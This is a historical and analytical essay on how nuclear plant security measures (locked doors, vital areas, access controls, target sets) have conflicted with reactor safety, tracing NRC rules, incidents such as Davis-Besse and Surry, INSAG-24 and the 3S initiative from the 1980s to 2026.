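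Six years later a typical plant had two rings of protection, according to GAO's *Additional Improvements Needed in Physical Security at Nuclear Powerplants* (1983). An alarmed fence enclosed the protected area, and guards searched everyone who came in. The vital areas inside it were locked rooms with equipment whose destruction could endanger the public. To enter one, an employee put a magnetic card into a reader. A computer checked the card, unlocked the door and recorded the visit.

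A lock that slows a saboteur can also slow reactor staff, who have to work a pump or valve by hand if it does not respond to the control room. The NRC saw this problem while drafting the rule. It considered requiring two people in any occupied vital area, or limiting each employee's access to set times within a shift, but adopted neither. According to *Re-examination of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements Associated with the Internal Threat* (Taylor, 1992), NRC staff recognised that some measures against insiders could be onerous and might interfere with running the plant. Soon after issuing the rule, the NRC ordered plants to make sure that their locks would not keep people in or out during an emergency, because several events and inspections had shown problems.

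The NRC also had to guard against insiders. In May 1979 people with authorised access to vital areas at the Surry plant in Virginia deliberately tried to damage new fuel. The agency responded with stricter access lists. To limit where each employee could go, it also encouraged plants to divide their vital areas into smaller compartments, which required more doors.

### The committee of 1982 and 1983

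One plant manager told the GAO that he did not want his operators worrying about "punching in and out of doors" in an emergency. His plant's computer tracked which room each person was in. If an operator ran out of the control room without using his card, the computer still recorded him as inside and would not let him into another vital area or back into the control room.

Some NRC inspectors had similar worries. In March 1982 one of the agency's regional offices set up a task force to examine a single plant. The task force found that the rules did not cover what guards should do in an operating emergency, and that no inspection checked whether security slowed the response. It warned headquarters that the same might be true throughout the industry.

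On 16 August 1982, the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked the staff which security measures might harm safety and how, what alternatives would do less harm without weakening security, and which requirements duplicated one another. Another commissioner had just visited San Onofre in California and found security so cumbersome that he wondered about its effect on safety. Palladino had formed the same impression at two other plants. Palladino added that the commission did not think reactors had too much protection.

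In *Safety/Safeguards Review Committee*, Burnett (1982) turned this request into a draft charter. Robert Burnett ran the NRC's security division and used "safeguards" in the older American sense. He proposed members from both safety and security, who would determine whether any conflict came from the regulations or from the way plants applied them. He also asked the more basic question of why a whole building should not be treated as one vital area.

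A committee of five began work in October, visited five plants and reported on 28 February 1983. The NRC published the report that May as NUREG-0992. The committee found no clear case in which security requirements had harmed safe operation, but it found a potential for harm that varied from plant to plant. In June the NRC sent the main points to every reactor owner in a notice, *Impact of Security Practices on Safe Operations* (1983). The notice warned that operators might be unable to get through a door quickly if the computer failed, if they made a mistake with the card system, or if someone had locked the door for a reason unrelated to security.

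The committee attributed most of these problems to choices made at individual plants, which understated the NRC's responsibility. In its notice, the NRC advised against requiring staff to type in codes and against the kind of tracking the plant manager had complained about, but it admitted that its own reviewers had encouraged some plants to install both. Five plants is also a small sample, and a visit on an ordinary day cannot show how the doors will work during an accident.

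The committee wanted the NRC to require each plant to review its security plans for their effect on safety, to give reasonable assurance that operators could reach vital equipment promptly, and to specify how far guards could relax their routine in an emergency. It also recommended psychological testing of new employees and wanted to keep the electronic searches at the gate. The notice added some inexpensive remedies, such as backup keys, an auditor with operating experience on the yearly security audit, and teaching guards and operators about each other's work. The GAO separately visited three plants, reached conclusions consistent with the committee's, and made no recommendations while the commissioners were considering the report.

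### Doors or background checks

Locks also offered little protection against employees. An employee without permission to enter a room could follow a colleague through the door. The GAO counted 11 incidents from 1980 to 1982 that might have been deliberate acts against equipment in vital areas, all apparently by people who worked at the plants. They included cut cables, closed valves on emergency water systems and tampering with a backup generator. None led to a release of radiation, and the NRC attributed them to grudges and labour disputes. One NRC official wrote in 1982 that access controls "were never intended to be effective against the insider" and that the agency had meant to replace or supplement them with checks on people's integrity.

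In July 1983 the NRC staff proposed rules against insider sabotage that would give operators easier access in emergencies and screen everyone more strictly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of outside experts on reactor technology, generally approved in its *ACRS Report on the Proposed Insider Safeguards Rules* (1983), but wanted to add psychological screening before employment. Two members, William Kerr and J. Carson Mark, objected that they had seen no convincing evidence that any test could identify a saboteur, and that using one would create a false sense of security. The committee was also uneasy about a plan to let unscreened workers into some areas while a reactor was shut down, because a shut-down plant can still have a serious accident.

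The NRC finished its rules on doors in August 1986, but its rules on people took much longer. It began requiring FBI record checks in 1987 and programmes against drug and alcohol abuse in 1989. Kerr and Mark lost their argument in 1991, when the NRC issued a general screening rule that required a background investigation, a psychological assessment and continued observation of employees' behaviour. Plants had to comply by April 1992.

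### Three tests of the locks

While the NRC was still working on the door rules, an emergency tested the committee's conclusion. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Feedwater boils in the steam generators, carrying heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel went on producing heat, and within minutes the second main pump had lost its steam supply. An operator then pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut off the backup feedwater. A colleague corrected the mistake in about a minute, but by then both backup pumps had shut down, and two valves stuck shut.

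By 1:44 the control room staff had run out of things to try. Someone had to restart the pumps and open the valves by hand, in locked compartments deep in the plant. The NRC sent a team to investigate, and its report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), describes almost step by step how this was done. Two men ran down three levels to the pump room, breaking the company's rule against running. The one behind threw the keys to the one in front, who had unlocked the hatch by the time his colleague caught up. Two others went to the stuck valves, which were chained and locked. One operator had no door keys and worried that his plastic card would break, as such cards sometimes did. The pair opened both valves in about three and a half minutes.

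The longest delay came after the men had reached the pumps. Neither of the first two had ever restarted a pump, and they failed to open the steam valves properly. A more experienced colleague then opened them with a valve wrench. The investigators thought operators who knew the equipment would have restored the backup water about five minutes sooner. The steam generators received no water for nearly 12 minutes. The reactor's manufacturer had estimated in a draft analysis that with no feedwater and no action by the operators, the core would begin to uncover after about 37 minutes.

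There is no record that locked doors delayed anyone at Davis-Besse, and Taylor's paper states explicitly that security delayed no one. The investigators still included the locks in their findings because the locks could have seriously hampered the operators and had worried them a good deal.

A safety precaution delayed the operators more than the doors did. Operators had once been able to start a small electric pump from the control room with a single switch. In January 1985 the owner closed four valves and removed the pump's fuses, because the pump's pipework was not built to withstand earthquakes and a break in it could have damaged the backup pumps in the same rooms. On the night of the accident the assistant shift supervisor went to four places to undo this, which took him about four minutes, though others who had practised the procedure needed 15 to 20.

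*Locked out at Limerick* (Lochbaum, 2011) describes the best-documented delay, which occurred that September during a test at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. The operators pretended to have abandoned the control room and tried to shut the reactor down from elsewhere. A valve failed to open, and the man sent to open it by hand found the room locked. Fifteen minutes later a technician arrived with the wrong key. When they got in, they found a padlocked chain on the valve. The padlock key was in the control room, so they used bolt cutters. The NRC doubted whether the operators could have cooled the core adequately in a real emergency. The door was locked to protect workers from radiation, and the chain was there to stop anyone from opening the valve by mistake, so neither lock was a precaution against sabotage.

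In December 1986 a security system failed during an accident at the Surry nuclear plant. A large pipe burst, and the steam burned several workers, four of whom died. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Pipe Rupture at Surry Nuclear Plant Kills Four Workers* describes how water got into a card reader about 50 feet away and shorted out the card system for the entire plant. Guards stood at the important doors for about 20 minutes until the system worked again. One operator was trapped for a time in a stairway. The owner later installed electric override switches.

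The new door rules had come out four months earlier. They required plants to allow for rapid entry and exit in an emergency and to review their security plans periodically for effects on safety. A general duty to check security changes for effects on safety, and safety changes for effects on security, came only in 2009. Miraglia (1987), in *Implementation of 10 CFR 73.55 Miscellaneous Amendments and Search Requirements*, explained to plant owners how the rules would work. Operators were to receive metal override keys at the start of each shift. Using a key would set off an alarm, and guards had to respond. If the power failed, it was safer for doors to unlock than to stay locked. Staff could suspend access controls altogether in an emergency affecting plant safety.

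### What the locks were worth

The NRC keeps a list of "generic issues", safety questions that may affect many plants, and ranks them to decide which deserve money. Locked doors became Generic Issue 81. A group of specialists considered them in 1984 but left out security doors, because the insider rules were already dealing with those. The NRC gave the issue its lowest ranking, "drop". The accident at Surry led the staff to reopen the issue and include failures of electronic locks.

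The NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety* sets out the calculation, which starts from an accident in which an operator must leave the control room to fix something. The doors would stop the operator only if the card system failed, there was no working override, and the operator could not break through the doors in time.

Records of 138 occasions on which fire-protection systems had gone off at plants included one that disabled the card system, so the staff used a probability of 1%. They assumed another 1% for a missing or broken override. Tests had shown that a crowbar or a large screwdriver would open a typical door in six minutes at most. Three doors at six minutes each, plus five minutes to fetch the tools, makes 23 minutes. The staff then assumed, arbitrarily as they admitted, that operators had a 10% chance of getting through within five minutes and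 a 90% chance within 23. In the fastest accident they examined, this gave a 12% chance of arriving too late. The probability that the doors would defeat the operator was therefore

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.000012,

or about one in 83,000. Because the inputs were so rough, the staff also tried much larger values in existing risk assessments for two reactors, Oconee 3 in South Carolina and Grand Gulf 1 in Mississippi.

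| Added chance that the operator fails | Core melts per million reactor-years, Oconee 3 | Core melts per million reactor-years, Grand Gulf 1 | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.08 | 24.75 | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.11 | 24.82 | Drop or low |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.42 | 25.43 | Low or medium |
| 1 in 100 | 17.54 | 31.49 | Medium or high |
| 1 in 10 | 49.68 | 92.16 | High |

Checking and changing the locks would cost about $1.1 million per plant, or $150 million for the 134 reactors running or planned. If the doors added a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, eight times the staff's highest estimate, the work would spare the public 520 person-rem (the combined dose of everyone exposed), at nearly $290,000 per person-rem. To impose a new requirement on existing plants, the NRC generally had to show that it would prevent at least ten core melts per million reactor-years. Perfect doors would have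 prevented fewer than seven, even if the existing doors added a one-in-100 chance of failure.

The weak point of the calculation is that it multiplies the three probabilities as if the failures were independent. At Surry, the accident destroyed the card system. If that always happened, the first factor would be 1 instead of 0.01, and the product would be 0.0012, close to the third row of the table. The priority would still be only low or medium. But if the accident also left the operators without a working override, the product would be 0.12, slightly worse than the last row. The reassuring result thus depends mostly on a mechanical override worked by an ordinary metal key. The staff reported that almost all plants had fitted such overrides by then.

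The calculation also did not count danger to workers, because the NRC has no authority over working conditions apart from radiation, so the man trapped in the stairway at Surry did not affect the ranking. Nor did it count the sabotage that locks might prevent. The NRC gave the issue a low priority in 1992. In a 2010 review, the staff found nothing in operating experience to change that view, noted that the regulations already required prompt access in emergencies, and dropped the issue.

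### Deciding which rooms to lock

Another way to reduce the conflict is to lock fewer rooms. Security analysts borrowed the fault tree from safety engineers to find out which rooms needed locks. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". For security, the analyst replaces each failure with the room where a person could cause it, and leaves out the probabilities used in safety assessments because an attacker chooses what to break.

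Take an invented plant with three rooms. Rooms 1 and 2 each contain a cooling pump, and either pump is enough. Room 3 contains the tank from which both pumps draw their water. A release follows if the plant loses the tank or both pumps:

release = 3 or (1 and 2).

An attacker therefore has two minimal combinations, room 3 alone or rooms 1 and 2 together. Attacking all three would also work, but it would be wasted effort. The defender has to keep the attacker out of at least one room in each combination. Room 3 must be protected, since it is a combination by itself, and so must either room 1 or room 2:

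no release = 3 protected and (1 protected or 2 protected).

The smallest sets to protect are rooms 3 and 1, or rooms 3 and 2.

| Rooms protected | Rooms the attacker can reach | Can the attacker cause a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | Yes, by wrecking both pumps |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | Yes, by draining the tank |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | No, pump 1 still works |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | No, pump 2 still works |

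The plant can choose one pump room to leave without a security lock. If pump 1 is the one operators most often have to restart by hand, they will want to lock room 2.

At first, under guidance from January 1978, the NRC treated essentially all safety equipment as vital, which in the example would mean three locks. The guidance distinguished rooms like 1 and 2 from rooms like room 3, where one act of sabotage is enough, but nobody used the distinction in practice because no regulation required stronger protection for rooms like room 3. The same year, the NRC hired Los Alamos National Laboratory to analyse each reactor separately. Meanwhile, eight teams of reviewers were approving security plans without a settled definition of what was vital, and about two-thirds of the approved plans probably fell short of the guidance.

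In May 1985 the NRC set up a committee under Frank Miraglia to resolve this. The committee finished in March 1986, and the agency published its report two years later as NUREG-1178, *Vital Equipment/Area Guidelines Study*. The committee recommended protecting the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, and one complete train of equipment that could shut the reactor down and keep it safely hot for at least eight hours. A train is one of the duplicate sets of pumps, valves, power supplies and instruments that can do the same job. In the example, this means protecting the tank and one pump.

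A list of vital rooms leaves out the connections between them, and the outside experts had warned in 1983 that plants were not protecting these connections. Miraglia's committee required protection for places where many cables come together, but not for ordinary cable runs unless an intruder could identify and reach the important cables. An attacker may also be able to disable a pump from its circuit breaker in another part of the plant, so the committee counted such places as vital too. The analyst has to find each of these places, because the method cannot protect against an action missing from the tree.

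Maintenance can make the list wrong for a few days. Suppose the plant has chosen to protect rooms 3 and 2, and pump 2 is in pieces for repair. An intruder now needs to reach only room 1, which has no lock. The committee dealt with this by requiring temporary measures, such as a guard at the other pump, whenever protected equipment was out of service. But it assumed that equipment would not break down during an attack, which is optimistic for a plan that depends on a single train. At Davis-Besse, a few weeks after the committee's work began, both backup trains failed within minutes of each other, and sabotage was not involved.

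The tree also does not distinguish between a stranger and an employee with a pass, but how much an employee can reach depends on how many compartments the plant locks separately. If rooms 1, 2 and 3 have separate locks, an employee cleared only for room 1 cannot cause a release. If all three are behind one outer door, an arrangement the NRC called a "vital island", operators can move freely once inside, but so can any insider with access. The NRC introduced the term in a 1984 proposal but removed it from the final rule because it had caused so much confusion about which arrangement the agency preferred. In 1992 plants still differed widely, though many of the more divided ones had merged some of their vital areas.

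### The staff's verdict in 1992

In September 1991 the commissioners asked whether the security rules against insiders might impair operators' ability to run a plant safely, and whether all of the rules were still necessary now that plants screened their employees. James Taylor, the NRC's senior staff official, answered in August 1992 that his staff had found no single measure that significantly affected safety. Barriers, access controls and compartments together had the greatest potential to affect it, but the effect was small. Since 1986 NRC teams had visited 50 sites, where they interviewed the security manager and at least one shift manager and one equipment operator, and walked the routes to the safety equipment. At two sites they found potential safety problems that needed attention, and both owners had corrected them.

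This was the regulator's judgement of its own rules, and the teams did not see the doors in use during an accident. But the result is consistent with what happened at Davis-Besse, and it covers ten times as many sites as the 1983 committee visited. The industry's trade body wanted to abolish several of the insider requirements. The regulator's staff did not accept all of its reasoning but proposed similar changes, including looser key controls, simpler access lists and fewer searches of guards already on duty. They expected a typical site to need three to five fewer security staff, and some sites as many as ten fewer.

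## 2001 to 2010: new security rules and the first attempts at joint management

In 1992 the NRC's staff expected American nuclear plants to need fewer security staff. That expectation ended on 11 September 2001, when hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Nobody attacked a nuclear site that day, but the hijackers had shown that terrorists could be well organised and willing to die, so officials could no longer count on the danger of radiation to keep them away.

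The American rules were also old. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which eventually replaced them, admitted that the agency had not substantially revised them for nearly 30 years. NRC staff had begun a revision before the attacks, which then delayed it.

### Four orders and a new office

A new regulation takes years because the NRC has to publish a proposal and answer public comments, so the agency began with four orders. The first, on 25 February 2002, required interim protective measures. These included preparations for large fires and explosions, and those preparations became important again after the Fukushima accident. In January 2003 the NRC tightened the checks on people who could enter a plant without an escort. On 29 April 2003 it issued one order on guard training and another that expanded the design basis threat.

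The companies rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them on 29 October 2004. The details are secret, but the agency gave a general list: more patrols, guards, guard posts and physical barriers, vehicle checks farther from the buildings, closer coordination with the police, and more thorough background investigations. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to keep testing plants' defences in mock attacks and opened the way for guards to carry machine guns.

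The NRC also created an Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which gave security specialists their own organisation. A different office still licensed reactors, so any rule that covered both security and reactor licensing needed both offices. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2006), the draft of the later regulation, lists a contact from each office for questions.

### New international rules

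International law on nuclear security also grew quickly, partly because of the attacks. The IAEA's safety and security advisers recalled in 2023 that, by the late 1990s, increased trafficking in nuclear material had already shown that the Physical Protection Convention needed strengthening. After 2001 the agency's governing bodies agreed to speed up that work.

| Instrument | Date | Binding | What it added |
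|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources | 2004 | No | Safety and security measures for sources used in medicine and industry |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Yes | Border controls and policing against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related materials |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Agreed 2005, in force 2007 | Yes | Penalties for nuclear terrorism under national law |
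| Amendment to the Physical Protection Convention | Agreed 2005, in force 2016 | Yes | Protection of domestic material and of facilities, including against sabotage |
| IAEA Nuclear Security Series | From 2006 | No | Guidance for states and operators |

Resolution 1540 is directed at people and groups outside government, whom the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely does not address. It also binds every state, including those that have signed no treaty on the subject. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism requires its members to define such acts as crimes and punish them. Nuclear safety law has no equivalent because accidents are unintentional. The IAEA's advisers regard this duty to define crimes as one of the two most obvious differences between nuclear security law and nuclear safety law, along with the duty to search for material that has already left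 official control.

Governments were slow to accept the 2005 amendment to the Physical Protection Convention. It took eleven years to enter into force, and in September 2021 it had 123 parties, compared with 160 for the original convention.

Of these instruments, the code of conduct did the most to bring safety and security together, and more than 140 states have promised in writing to follow it as far as they can. Safety and security are easy to combine for radioactive sources, because a locked store both keeps thieves out and protects passers-by from radiation. For nuclear plants, the IAEA published its security guidance separately from its safety standards, although a joint task force suggested in 2009 that the two series eventually merge.

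### More barriers, more chances of conflict

Almost every improvement on the NRC's list changed how people and vehicles moved around a plant. Similar measures had led to the dispute over locked doors in the 1980s. The companies now introduced many more of them in less than three years, and secrecy limited how many people could review the plans for side effects.

Critics of the industry worried about the opposite problem, that engineers might weaken a plant's security without noticing. In 2003 the NRC asked for public comment on a petition from the Union of Concerned Scientists and the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California. The petitioners wanted operators to evaluate whether each proposed change, test or experiment would reduce protection against sabotage, and to get the NRC's approval before going ahead with any that would. They also asked for protection against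 aircraft, which the NRC considered separately and settled in 2007.

In November 2005 the NRC agreed to consider the first request. By then its staff had widened the idea to cover security measures that could harm safety as well as engineering changes that could harm security, so both would need the same scrutiny.

### A duty to check every change

The result was section 73.58 of the federal nuclear regulations, which operating plants had to follow by 31 March 2010. Under the NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, an operator must "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security" before changing the plant's configuration, condition or security. The assessment must include the site's emergency plan. The requirement covers both planned and unplanned work, and the examples in the Code of Federal Regulations include building work,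 new procedures, maintenance, restrictions on access and changes in what guards or operators do. If the operator finds a potential conflict, it must inform the right staff and take measures that maintain both safety and security.

Suppose a security manager wants to put a row of concrete blocks across a service road to stop anyone driving a lorry bomb up to the emergency generator building. The blocks are a physical modification, so someone has to assess them before they are installed. The assessor finds that the fire brigade uses this road to reach the generators and that the detour would add four minutes. The emergency plan also designates the road as an escape route for staff.

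The security manager now has to tell the fire chief, the emergency planner and the shift manager. They might agree to replace one block with a strong steel gate and keep a key in the fire engine. Since a gate may be weaker than a block, the security staff must check that it would still stop the lorry. If the gate takes three months to arrive, the plant could put the blocks in place now and keep a fire engine on the inner side until the gate arrives.

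Plant staff must also check whether maintenance work would weaken security. For example, before electricians cut the power to part of the site for a day, they must find out whether this would switch off any security cameras. If so, the plant can post a guard there until the power is back.

The regulation does not set a threshold for a harmful effect or prescribe a method for finding one. Any remedy must maintain both safety and security under the existing regulations, so a plant cannot break a security requirement for the sake of safety, or the reverse. This rule helps when one option falls below the minimum, but is less helpful when both the gate and the blocks are acceptable and the staff disagree about which is better.

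The check is broader than the one the petitioners requested, since it covers harm to safety as well as to security. It is also weaker, since an operator does not need the NRC's approval for a change merely because it reduces protection against sabotage, though other licensing rules may still require approval. Where they do not, the NRC has to rely on inspections to find out whether companies make these assessments well.

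Industry representatives objected that the draft rule seemed to require a large new programme and gave no credit for existing ones. The NRC replied that it did not want new programmes where existing procedures were adequate. It justified the requirement as a substantial improvement in safety that was worth its cost. A paper review costs far less than the lock changes that the agency had given low priority in 1992. However, a company with a poor review process could perhaps comply by just adding a checkbox to a form.

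### When guards depend on operators

The 2009 regulation also required security planners to use "target sets". These resemble the minimal combinations in the vital-area analysis, but they list equipment instead of rooms and can include operator actions. If operators at the invented plant with one tank and two pumps could replace the tank's water by connecting a hose to a river, attackers would have to prevent this as well as drain the tank.

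The plant may count the hose only under strict conditions:

- The operators have enough time and can get to the place where they need to work.
- The attackers cannot interfere.
- The equipment is available and ready for use.
- The plant has an approved procedure, and staff have practised it under similar conditions.

A guard commander cannot judge most of these conditions without help from people who run the reactor. The plant must also track changes to the equipment in each target set, so that its defence plan accounts for a pump taken apart for repair.

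The NRC made a similar compromise for severe weather. Under the earlier rules, a plant could suspend security measures in an emergency to protect the public, but not to protect its own guards from a hurricane. The new regulation allows this if no adequate alternative is apparent. The security supervisor recommends the suspension, and a licensed senior reactor operator has to approve it. One commenter thought an operations manager on shift should also be able to decide, but the NRC refused because it wanted the decision made by someone who had fully considered the effects on the reactor.

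By 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations also applied Section 73.58 to reactors licensed under the new rules for advanced designs. But the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published that June, would delete the section. It follows an order by President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor security. The proposal would still require plants to audit their "safety/security interface activities", so some form of the duty could survive.

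### INSAG-24: one purpose and one level of risk

In August 2010 the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Group published INSAG-24, its first report devoted to the relationship between safety and security. The group's chairman, Richard Meserve, had led the NRC when it issued the first orders after the attacks. The IAEA's security advisers helped with the report, but Meserve notes in the foreword that it does not necessarily reflect their views.

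The IAEA's safety group starts from the purpose that safety and security share, which is to protect people, society and the environment. At a power plant, both do this mainly by preventing a large release of radioactive material. The group therefore holds as a principle that the acceptable risk is the same for both. For both, operators should keep radiation risks as low as they reasonably can, taking social and economic factors into account, and the strength of each measure should match the risk.

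The group accepts that probabilistic methods do not work well for security, so a regulator cannot check this principle with figures. The same difficulty affects the group's advice on conflicts. It thinks close cooperation between specialists can resolve many of them, and that managers should settle the rest by minimising the overall risk to the public. For the concrete blocks, managers would have to compare a four-minute delay in fighting a fire with the chance of a lorry bomb attack. Plants have records of fires but probably none of lorry bombs, so the managers will have to use their judgement, and a former police officer may weigh the two dangers differently from an engineer.

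### What helps and what gets in the way

The group gives many examples of measures for one purpose that help or hinder the other:

| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on the other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Containment building | Safety | Helps: protects the reactor from an assault |
| Duplicate safety equipment | Safety | Helps: attackers have to disable several targets |
| Passive systems, which need little or no human action | Safety | Helps: they may be harder to tamper with |
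| Design that tolerates human error | Safety | Helps: gives some protection against insiders |
| Records of who has entered | Security | Helps: show whether everyone has left in an emergency |
| Barriers that delay intruders | Security | Hinders: may keep firefighters out or staff in |
| Firing positions for guards | Security | Hinders: safety equipment may be in the line of fire |
| Heavy bunkers around equipment | Security | Hinders: make maintenance and inspection harder |
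| Quick ways in and out | Safety | Hinders: attackers may use them |

Most of the helpful measures come from safety engineers, and most of the obstructive ones come from security staff. This may partly reflect who wrote the report, but it also reflects the order in which many plants added their protections. Engineers had built the containment and duplicate pumps before anyone added firing positions, so the later measure was usually the one that got in the way.

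Safety designers duplicate equipment so that a plant can survive the failure of one set. This also makes sabotage harder, because an intruder has to disable both sets, but the advantage depends on walls and distance between them. If two pumps stand side by side, one explosive charge may be enough to disable both. Separating them also protects against fire and flooding. This is a good reason for security specialists to comment on a layout while it is still a drawing, and the group recommends coordinating safety and security from the first concept to decommissioning.

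Some conflicts occur only during refuelling or major building work, when hundreds of contractors may need to enter areas that are normally closed to them. The contractors maintain the plant's equipment, but an insider can more easily go unnoticed among so many new people. The group wanted extra access controls in these periods, and a procedure for checking whether any change of design, layout or working method would harm safety or security. The NRC's new regulation had just made such a check compulsory in the United States.

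### Publish the mistake or hide it?

INSAG-24 accepts that safety and security specialists follow almost opposite rules on information. It recommends sharing most safety information openly and keeping most security information confidential, partly because news of one attack may encourage imitators.

A single document, such as a probabilistic safety assessment, can contain information useful to both safety engineers and saboteurs. If a safety engineer finds that a broken pipe, failed pumps and a lost backup supply will coincide only once in a million reactor-years, he may turn to more likely accidents. That frequency doesn't matter to a saboteur, who would cause all three failures himself and could use the assessment to choose them.

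The safety group wants plants to protect such details. It also notes that an ordinary equipment failure sometimes reveals a weakness an attacker could use, so the operator may have to limit what it shares. Other plants with the same equipment then learn less about a fault that could cause an accident. The group leaves managers to decide how much to share and offers no test for deciding.

Withholding details also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the security measures. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Ensuring Safety, Security and Safeguards in Nuclear Power* (2013), an account of a one-day conference in Preston, England, the closing panel agreed that secrecy "must never be a cover for incompetence". The panel wanted the industry to find ways to learn from experience in security as it does in safety. Plants' security managers could, for example, share incident reports with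 each other without publishing them. That would spread lessons about guards and fences, but would not help a safety engineer who lacked permission to read the reports.

Secrecy also slows designers. American companies have had to process safeguards information on computers with no network connection. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC calls this a significant burden, especially for companies that want to design security into a new reactor. An engineer working on the cooling system cannot open the security analysis on the computer that holds the plant drawings. The proposal would let staff view such information over a suitably protected network. The restriction came from treating the information much like military secrets, although it is not classified and the plants are defending against terrorists and criminals rather than foreign intelligence services.

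### One chain of command

INSAG-24's main organisational recommendation is that a single management structure at each site should have ultimate responsibility for both safety and security. It also recommends that the operator have one command centre for emergencies. If the head of security and the head of operations reported to different organisations, each could give sensible orders that made the other's work impossible. For example, guards might seal a corridor that operators needed to use to reach a pump.

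Sharing a manager does not remove the differences between engineers and former police officers or soldiers. The group recommends that managers teach each side why the other's work matters and take account of their different backgrounds. At the Preston conference, Mark Bassett, a senior British regulator, considered culture a bigger obstacle than law. Roger Howsley, director of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which promotes good practice, pointed out that most nuclear companies had board committees for finance, the environment and safety, but very few had one for security.

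The recommendation is hardest to follow during an attack. An operator can prepare for a fire largely by itself, but it cannot defend a plant against every possible enemy. The state describes the threat, sends reinforcements and may have to retake the plant by force. INSAG-24 still gives the operator the main responsibility for safety and security on the site. Outside forces should generally consult the operator closely before they act, so that they don't, for example, shoot at equipment that cools the core. The operator and the state should agree in advance on procedures for emergencies that may leave no time to consult.

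To test these arrangements, the group proposes joint exercises in which attackers enter the plant and try to cause an accident. The guards do most of the responding at first, but operators soon have to deal with damaged equipment while the fighting continues. The exercises could show whether the police know which rooms matter and whether a fire crew can enter before the shooting stops. They could also expose a gap in the advice. If attackers hold the control room and staff can't monitor the reactor from anywhere else, the police may have nobody to consult who knows the reactor's condition.

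Škanata and Debrecin (2016), in *Safety And Security In Nuclear Power Sector*, are more optimistic. They follow INSAG-24 closely but add that safety and security are already "fully integrated" in emergency response, without citing a case or an exercise to support this. Emergency planning is a natural place to start integrating the two, because evacuation and medical care are much the same whatever caused the release. But the measures inside the plant differ, and in 2010 the safety group still saw a need to recommend coordinated plans and joint exercises.

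### Japan's proposal for three

In July 2008, two years before INSAG-24, G8 leaders meeting in Hokkaido launched a Japanese initiative to combine safeguards with safety and security. The initiative, which became known as 3S, was intended mainly for countries planning their first nuclear power plants. These countries were to build up laws, institutions and trained staff for all three areas from the start, with help from the IAEA and states that already had reactors.

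The proposal suited Japan's position. Japan has no nuclear weapons, so all its civil nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, and it was building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Japanese operators had to satisfy safeguards inspectors as well as safety and security officials. Safeguards inspections were a minor matter for most American operators, which may help explain why the NRC's 2009 regulation covered only safety and security.

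The initiative created no binding duties. In the following years universities and other organisations held courses and workshops on 3S, and advice on drafting nuclear laws began to include the idea. Sanders and colleagues recount that the IAEA lists safeguards, safety and security among 19 issues that a newcomer country should consider when it commits to nuclear power, invites bids and prepares to operate a plant. It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the summit, since newcomers would have needed advice on all three anyway. The IAEA's General Conference took a narrower approach in 2008. It adopted separate resolutions on safety and on nuclear terrorism, and in the safety resolution it asked the agency's staff to coordinate safety and security.

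Seven years after the summit, Sanders and colleagues found that specialists still seldom connected safety, security and safeguards. Specialists usually worked on two areas together, most often safety with security, or security with nuclear material accounting. Few had expertise in all three fields, and designers knew especially little about safeguards.

### Why the safety group left safeguards out

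INSAG-24 mentions all three fields in its first sentence but then leaves safeguards aside for two reasons. A power reactor offers few opportunities for diversion unless it uses fresh mixed oxide fuel, and safeguards there do not usually affect safety the way security does. Seals and cameras, for example, do not block fire engines or expose pumps to gunfire, and they may even help to detect a theft. INSAG agrees that safeguards "need to be integrated" but does not say how. Škanata and Debrecin omit safeguards on much the same grounds.

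Sanders and colleagues disagree, and call a joint approach to all three imperative. They say conflicts can arise because safety and security staff try to keep people away from nuclear material, while safeguards inspectors need to reach it. Inspectors also want information about the plant that security staff may want to restrict. To find where the three fields conflict or support each other, Sanders and colleagues went through the IAEA's model safeguards agreement article by article. For example, they marked unannounced inspections as a source of conflict with both safety and security. They marked the stocktaking of nuclear material as a benefit to both, since specialists in all three fields need to know where the material is and how much there is.

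This is useful as a checklist, but Sanders and colleagues concede that the ratings are subjective and depend on the plant. The ratings also do not show how serious the conflicts are. At a power reactor, an unannounced inspection may mean finding an escort, a radiation badge and a safe time to enter. This is inconvenient, but much easier to deal with than a barrier that delays firefighters. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors may need instruments inside the process and frequent access to plutonium, which can affect the building's layout and its guards' work.

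"3S" is therefore more useful as a list for a government drafting its first nuclear laws than as a description of daily work at a power reactor. The NRC's 2026 proposal makes a similar distinction. For sites other than power reactors that hold moderate amounts of weapons-relevant material, it proposes a check worded almost exactly like section 73.58, but adds the control and accounting of nuclear material to safety and security. Control and accounting here refers to the operator's own bookkeeping under American law, not to IAEA inspection, though inspectors rely on such records where they visit.

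## 2011: Fukushima and a precaution first required against terrorism

A nuclear plant's guards must be able to defeat the attackers described in the design basis threat, but they are not expected to stop an airliner. The NRC's first order after the 2001 attacks, issued on 25 February 2002, therefore required every American plant to prepare to cool its reactor core and used fuel after fires or explosions had destroyed a large part of the site. This requirement was in a section labelled B.5.b. In 2011 a tsunami did comparable damage to the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had not made these preparations. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the preparations might have prevented the accident.

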